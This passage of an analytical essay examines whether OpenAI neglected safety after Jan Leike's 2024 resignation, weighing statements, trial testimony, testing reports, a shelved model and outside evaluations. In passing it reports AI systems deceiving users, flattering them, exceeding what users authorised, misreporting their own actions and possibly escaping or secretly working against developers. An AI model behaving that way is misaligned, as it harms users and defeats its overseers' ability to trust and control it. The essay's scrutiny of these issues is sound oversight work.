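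LeCun has himself proposed safety measures for machines that do not exist. He told TIME that engineers could hard-wire objectives into an AI system so that it could not produce outputs that broke them, and he compared the task to writing laws for people. He had also published a sketch of a future AI system in which a built-in component, the Intrinsic Cost, scores how undesirable a situation is, and the system plans its actions to keep that score low. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argued that such a system would probably have reasons to escape human control and deceive people, and that nobody knows how to write an Intrinsic Cost that would reliably prevent this while leaving the system able to do advanced research. Byrnes could be wrong, since he was working from vague ideas. But the two men were having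 a useful argument about the safety of a machine before anyone had built it, which LeCun's comparison with the sex of angels seems to rule out.

The history of aviation is also less reassuring than LeCun suggests. Modern airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) points out that reaching that rate took decades, and that AI is changing faster than human institutions adapt. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe. An early start is more valuable the harder and slower safety engineering is. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new kind of AI takes 20 years to make safe and that engineers could do five years of the work in advance. If they wait for the design, people live with an unsafe machine for 20 years instead of 15.

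LeCun answers that mistakes with AI, like mistakes with cars and aircraft, "may hurt some people" but will not wipe out humanity. If he is right, people will be able to learn from accidents. But Leike's side disputes his claim that humanity would survive, and the safety record of airliners can't settle the question, because no air crash could have killed everyone. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told the Wall Street Journal that he hoped LeCun was right but did not want to leave the public's protection to competition between companies and the profit motive.

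### The safety staff as a faction

LeCun also distrusts the people raising the alarm. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members work on AI risk. LeCun called the movement "super toxic" and said its adherents in AI laboratories suffered from a "paranoia" that led them to make poor decisions.

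LeCun opposes slowing AI development, largely because he thinks the technology is still too limited to need it, and he wants engineers to build in safeguards. This sets him apart from accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and think calls for caution do more harm than good.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen declared his belief in accelerationism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He argued there that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published that June, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is not alive and did not evolve to want anything. He divided the people calling for restrictions into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation. He thought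 belief in AI risk had become cult-like.

Andreessen is right that delay can do harm, since people will die waiting for a cure that an AI system would have found. But this supports speed only if going faster does not lead to a larger loss. Andreessen rules out the largest loss by saying that machines have no desires, and this reply fails for the same reason as LeCun's orangutan argument. Leike, in any case, had asked for a different division of effort, not a halt. The bootlegger charge also applies to accelerationists. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Nvidia sells the chips those companies use, and its chief executive argued against a slowdown in September 2026 with the words "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

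Several people interpreted the departures of May 2024 as factional conflict, though their remarks do not show that they were accelerationists. Ben Landau-Taylor joked that "safetyists" cheered when they purged their rivals and were appalled when their rivals purged them. He was referring to Altman's firing in November 2023, and as evidence he showed two forum comments saying it would be right to fire Altman if he was endangering humanity.

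The joke works only if the firing was a safety purge and the people who left in May were behind it. Sutskever did vote to fire Altman, but over his honesty and management. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. Leike fits the story even less well, because during the crisis he publicly called for the board that had fired Altman to resign. The two forum comments were conditional, and a person need not belong to a faction to believe that a chief executive who endangers humanity should go.

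A more sympathetic version holds that the clash was inevitable. A commenter called Danbmil99 saw a basic divide at OpenAI between people who feared AI would end in disaster and people who wanted to accelerate it, and thought the conflict sharpened as the technology advanced. He was not defending the company, and suspected that Altman did not take the danger seriously. Still, his description suggests a defence: a team inclined to slow things down was bound to fall out with the managers of a growing business, so its leader's departure does not prove that the company neglected safety. But those managers had created the team, put Leike in charge of it and promised it a fifth of the company's compute. If they knew they would not tolerate what such a team would ask for, the promise was empty from the start.

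### Why they did not say more

The remaining argument, about courage, came from a commentator called Mason before Leike had explained his resignation. Mason wrote that people who believed their company was about to destroy humanity would break their confidentiality agreements rather than resign and post cryptic remarks. Because Sutskever and Leike had not broken theirs, Mason thought the resignations were "a nothingburger".

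Leike published his thread the next day. Other staff had left quietly, but OpenAI's exit agreements explain much of their silence. Kelsey Piper reported how the agreements worked. New employees agreed in writing to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or OpenAI would reduce their stake in its profits to zero. For many, that stake was worth more than their salary. Few gave the clause much thought, because a general release normally just means that both sides give up legal claims. OpenAI's version also contained the ban on criticism, which covered even remarks based on public information, and a ban on revealing that the agreement existed. Former staff who signed still faced pressure, because they could sell their stakes only at events that OpenAI ran and could bar them from.

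Some people did make the sacrifice that Mason's argument requires. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. In June, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team, joined others in asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks without retaliation, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This sequence is roughly what one would expect if the agreements had been keeping people quiet.

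Mason's argument still has some merit. John David Pressman, who was moderately worried by the resignations, took Leike's initial silence as a sign that no catastrophe was imminent. This seems right, but Leike never said one was imminent. A person can think both that a company is badly prepared for a danger some years off and that a ruinous lawsuit now would not help.

### How far the worry spread

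Concern about safety persisted at OpenAI after Leike's team of about 20 people had gone, which suggests that it was not just the creed of one small group. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. The three were safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", so they had a stake in the letter's success.

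The 394 signers are too many to be what remained of a team of 20, and they were asking for something their employer had commercial reasons to dislike. They were still a minority of OpenAI's several thousand employees, and someone could have signed without fearing extinction. Signatures from 2026 also cannot show what the staff thought in May 2024, before the long-running model and the Hugging Face breach.

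According to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, LeCun claimed in November 2026 that Dario Amodei had left OpenAI "because he wasn't going to have control", and that Amodei exaggerated the dangers of AI so that governments would ban openly available models. Even if LeCun were right about Amodei's motives, that would not settle whether the models are dangerous.

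One part of the ideological reading holds up. People who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to apply for jobs preventing it, so a safety team's agreement that the danger is grave is weak evidence, because most members believed it before they joined. Their beliefs also affect how much safety work they consider enough, and someone who expects superintelligence within the decade will find almost any budget too small. There is similar selection on the other side, since people who think the danger is slight are happier to build products and hold equity that rises with sales.

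Selection matters much less when safety staff report what they saw. Whether managers refused a request for compute or cut a test short does not depend on anyone's view of extinction. Readers who discount Leike's fears can still check the factual part of his complaint against the company's records and the accounts of people who did not share those fears.

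## The dispute over what OpenAI did

OpenAI's leaders had said the danger was real, so they defended their record after Leike left. Greg Brockman and Sam Altman posted a joint statement on 18 May 2024, and two board members published an article twelve days later. Both sides have since gained evidence from a court case, a shelved model and the firing of three safety researchers.

### The statement by Brockman and Altman

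According to Quartz, the statement came out on a Saturday, a day after OpenAI told Wired that it had disbanded the Superalignment team. Brockman and Altman wrote that OpenAI had made the world more aware of the risks and opportunities of AGI, called for international governance of AGI "before such calls were popular", and helped to pioneer the testing of AI systems for catastrophic risks. They also wrote that it had been laying the foundations for releasing stronger systems safely. They gave the example of GPT-4, which they said had taken a great deal of safety work before its launch and more afterwards, as OpenAI learned how people misused it.

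They said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and that OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework for this purpose. They said they did not know when future systems would reach OpenAI's safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

Leike had not denied most of this. He had complained about how OpenAI divided its effort, and a list of the company's achievements does not show what it gave up for them. Brockman and Altman gave no figure for computing power and did not mention the promised 20%. They did name scalable oversight, the supervision of AI whose work people cannot check unaided, as a hard problem OpenAI still had to solve. This had been a large part of the work of Leike's team. Brockman and Altman therefore confirmed that the work mattered, but they did not explain why the people leading it had felt short of resources.

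Another OpenAI employee, who posts on X as roon, wrote that he did not "endorse the rest of this thread", though he agreed with Leike's closing appeal to the staff. He did not say which parts he rejected.

The remark about release dates was the most useful thing in the statement, because outsiders could later check it.

### What the WilmerHale review settled

Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, and Larry Summers, then a fellow member, replied in The Economist on 30 May 2024 to two former members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and left the board when he came back. Kachwala reports in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* that the two stood by the firing and thought the loss of senior safety staff was a bad sign for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself.

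Taylor and Summers relied on WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing, which was commissioned by a board committee they had chaired. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and read more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development. Taylor and Summers took this to mean that no AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They also said they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

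WilmerHale's review helps Altman. It found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", a conclusion the lawyers would have been unlikely to reach if they had discovered him suppressing a warning about a dangerous model.

But the safety finding is about the old board's motives, which reveal little about how much safety work OpenAI did. A board might fire an executive for dishonesty whether or not the company's products were safe. The old board said it fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid". Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that Taylor and Summers had rebutted a claim that the old board never made. WilmerHale supported the old board on this point, concluding that the board's public statement had "accurately recounted" its reasons.

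Candour also matters for safety. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked. She has not published her evidence. If she is right, the board could not supervise safety, however good the products were. By Marcus's account, Taylor and Summers did not engage with the substance of what she said. They did respond to her complaint that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, pointing out that the underlying model had been available for more than eight months. An anonymous post on X had made a similar point, and Marcus argued in reply that a tool for programmers is different from a chatbot for the public.

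WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, ten weeks before Leike's thread, so it could not have investigated his charge. Outsiders also have little information about the review. OpenAI published a summary, but Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. OpenAI described several briefings that the lawyers gave the committee, but it did not mention a written report.

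### Sworn testimony

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders, and several witnesses testified about safety. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). However, the verdict is not evidence that OpenAI's safety record is good, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

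Rosie Campbell gave the testimony closest to Leike's charge. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She said that during her years at OpenAI, the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). At the end of 2024 the company told her it was dissolving her team. It offered the members a chance to find other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and she left.

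Campbell was not on Leike's team, so her testimony gives him some independent support. But it is still an impression, and it could be accurate even if OpenAI's total safety work was growing, only more slowly than its product business.

McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. She had come to doubt that the nonprofit's board was really supervising the business, when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

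The most specific allegation, and the least well supported, came from Musk's lawyer, who contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer did not know whether the allegation was true. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour to say what the alleged facts would mean if Musk proved them.

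Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reports that several of OpenAI's own witnesses disputed the claim that the company had given up its safety commitments. One, OpenAI's "chief futurist", recalled that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's own commitment to safety. This damages Musk's credibility on safety, but it has little to do with how OpenAI treated Leike's team years after Musk had left.

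The futurist, Joshua Achiam, offered a broader defence in June 2026, arguing that OpenAI's governance had been tested and that Anthropic's had not. The argument has some merit, because nobody knows how Anthropic's board would behave in a crisis like that of November 2023, and OpenAI did respond to its own by enlarging the board and setting up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. But the test went badly. After the directors dismissed the chief executive, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the directors had agreed to take him back. Achiam has said that the old board meant well but handled the matter very badly. A safeguard that has failed once is not obviously better than an untested one, and the comparison does not answer a complaint about OpenAI's priorities.

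### Computing power and testing time

The evidence that OpenAI denied its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised is consistent but comes mostly from anonymous sources. A member of the team told TechCrunch in May 2024 that OpenAI had often refused its requests for even a fraction of the promised 20%. Fortune's sources later gave much the same account, though Leike's own complaint was milder.

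A defender can say that the promise covered four years and only ten months had passed. Every group in an AI laboratory wants more chips than it gets, and people whose requests were refused are the most likely to call a reporter. These are fair reasons for caution about the exact figure, but they are weaker as a defence of OpenAI, which has the allocation records and could have answered with a number.

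OpenAI also can't easily argue that it lacked the money. At the trial its lawyer emphasised that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, and asked Schizer whether there was any part of the mission it could not pursue for lack of money. OpenAI was much less rich in 2024, but a company that could raise money on that scale was choosing where its chips went, and Leike's complaint was about that choice. The team probably got much less computing power than it had reason to expect, though how much less is unknown.

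Reports about testing give the kind of example that Leike's thread lacked. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o so that OpenAI could meet its May launch date. OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week. A member of the team responsible said that the timing was tight but the week was enough to complete them, and the company denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, when some had previously had months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

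Automation can save time without making a test worse, but testers also need time to notice problems that no existing test covers. The flattering version of GPT-4o, launched later that month, had such a problem. Blaming the schedule for that launch would go too far, since OpenAI had overridden its testers' unease. But the two reports do suggest that launch dates determined how long OpenAI spent on testing, whereas a company with a strong safety culture would set launch dates according to the testing needed.

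### The Preparedness Framework and the model OpenAI held back

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's main evidence that it has a procedure for putting safety first. In the 2023 version, OpenAI committed to scoring each advanced model as a low, medium, high or critical risk in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would release a model only if the score was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing one that remained critical. This is a real constraint, because it commits the company in advance to withholding a model or ending its development, even if it might lose money by doing so.

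However, OpenAI also does the scoring under the Framework and can change its rules. In April 2025 it added a clause saying it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it would publicly announce any such change and that the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, the clause weakens the promise when competition is strongest. Reading the Framework is also not enough to judge it, since OpenAI carried out the GPT-4o tests that the Washington Post described under it.

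A better test came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether the model stayed within what its user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately.

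This delay is the strongest fact in OpenAI's favour. Brockman and Altman had said in 2024 that safety might delay a release, and in this case it did. Jain gave specific reasons concerning the model's own conduct, which is much closer to Leike's field than offensive language or bad medical advice. KTOK's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused training on its most advanced models until it had further safeguards.

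The circumstances make the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 harder to read as evidence of OpenAI's culture. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision in the context of a wider push in the industry to slow down. The decision also came two months after the Hugging Face breach, and another such incident after a launch would have done the company serious harm. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in use by mid-November, so holding back GPT-6.1 may not have hurt its business much. These circumstances don't make the decision less sensible, but a company that acts safely under pressure in 2026 might not have done so in 2024, when far fewer people were watching.

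### Outside evaluators

OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its work. After the Hugging Face breach it brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company.

OpenAI's embedded assessment programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will search the company's largest training run of its kind for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to judge how well the company's internal tests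 detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

These are serious questions, and the terms give the assessors some protection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not suppress a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

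The evaluators can still see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An evaluator can learn a lot about a model under these rules, but it would have more trouble learning that a manager had ignored a warning, because the person most likely to reveal this would have to do so with the company's knowledge.

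OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thought people should welcome the programme while recognising that it fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right. As with the 20%, OpenAI made a generous pledge and delivered only part of it.

### The three researchers

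In early October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no more specifics.

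The researchers dispute this. Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR as its technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still working out its rules during the investigation and that he had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni said he had been negotiating with other companies about keeping AI systems monitorable, with senior managers' knowledge, and had removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang still had access to an executive's email after asking the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's research to The Information, a technology news site.

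Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, but the evidence does not establish that. A company has to protect its secrets, and people can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. However, OpenAI says the policies were clear and the researchers say they were unfinished, and OpenAI could do much to settle this by naming the policies. Until it does, other employees cannot know which conversations with outside experts might get them fired. The letter includes a request for this guidance.

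It also contains unexpected support for OpenAI. The three wrote that they had been able to "raise safety concerns and disagree openly", that the company had encouraged them to consult independent organisations, and that they were "immensely proud" to have worked there. They had just lost their jobs, so they had little reason to flatter OpenAI, although they were also appealing to it to change course. Their praise counts against the idea that OpenAI had silenced its safety staff by 2026.

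It counts for less against Leike. Apart from Wang's internship in 2019, the three worked at OpenAI after he had left, and their claim that openness went back to the company's beginnings is hard to reconcile with the exit agreements. Leike had also been able to disagree with OpenAI's leaders, and by his own account did so for quite some time, but his complaint was about what they went on to do. The researchers warn that the firings have now made their former colleagues afraid to disagree at all.
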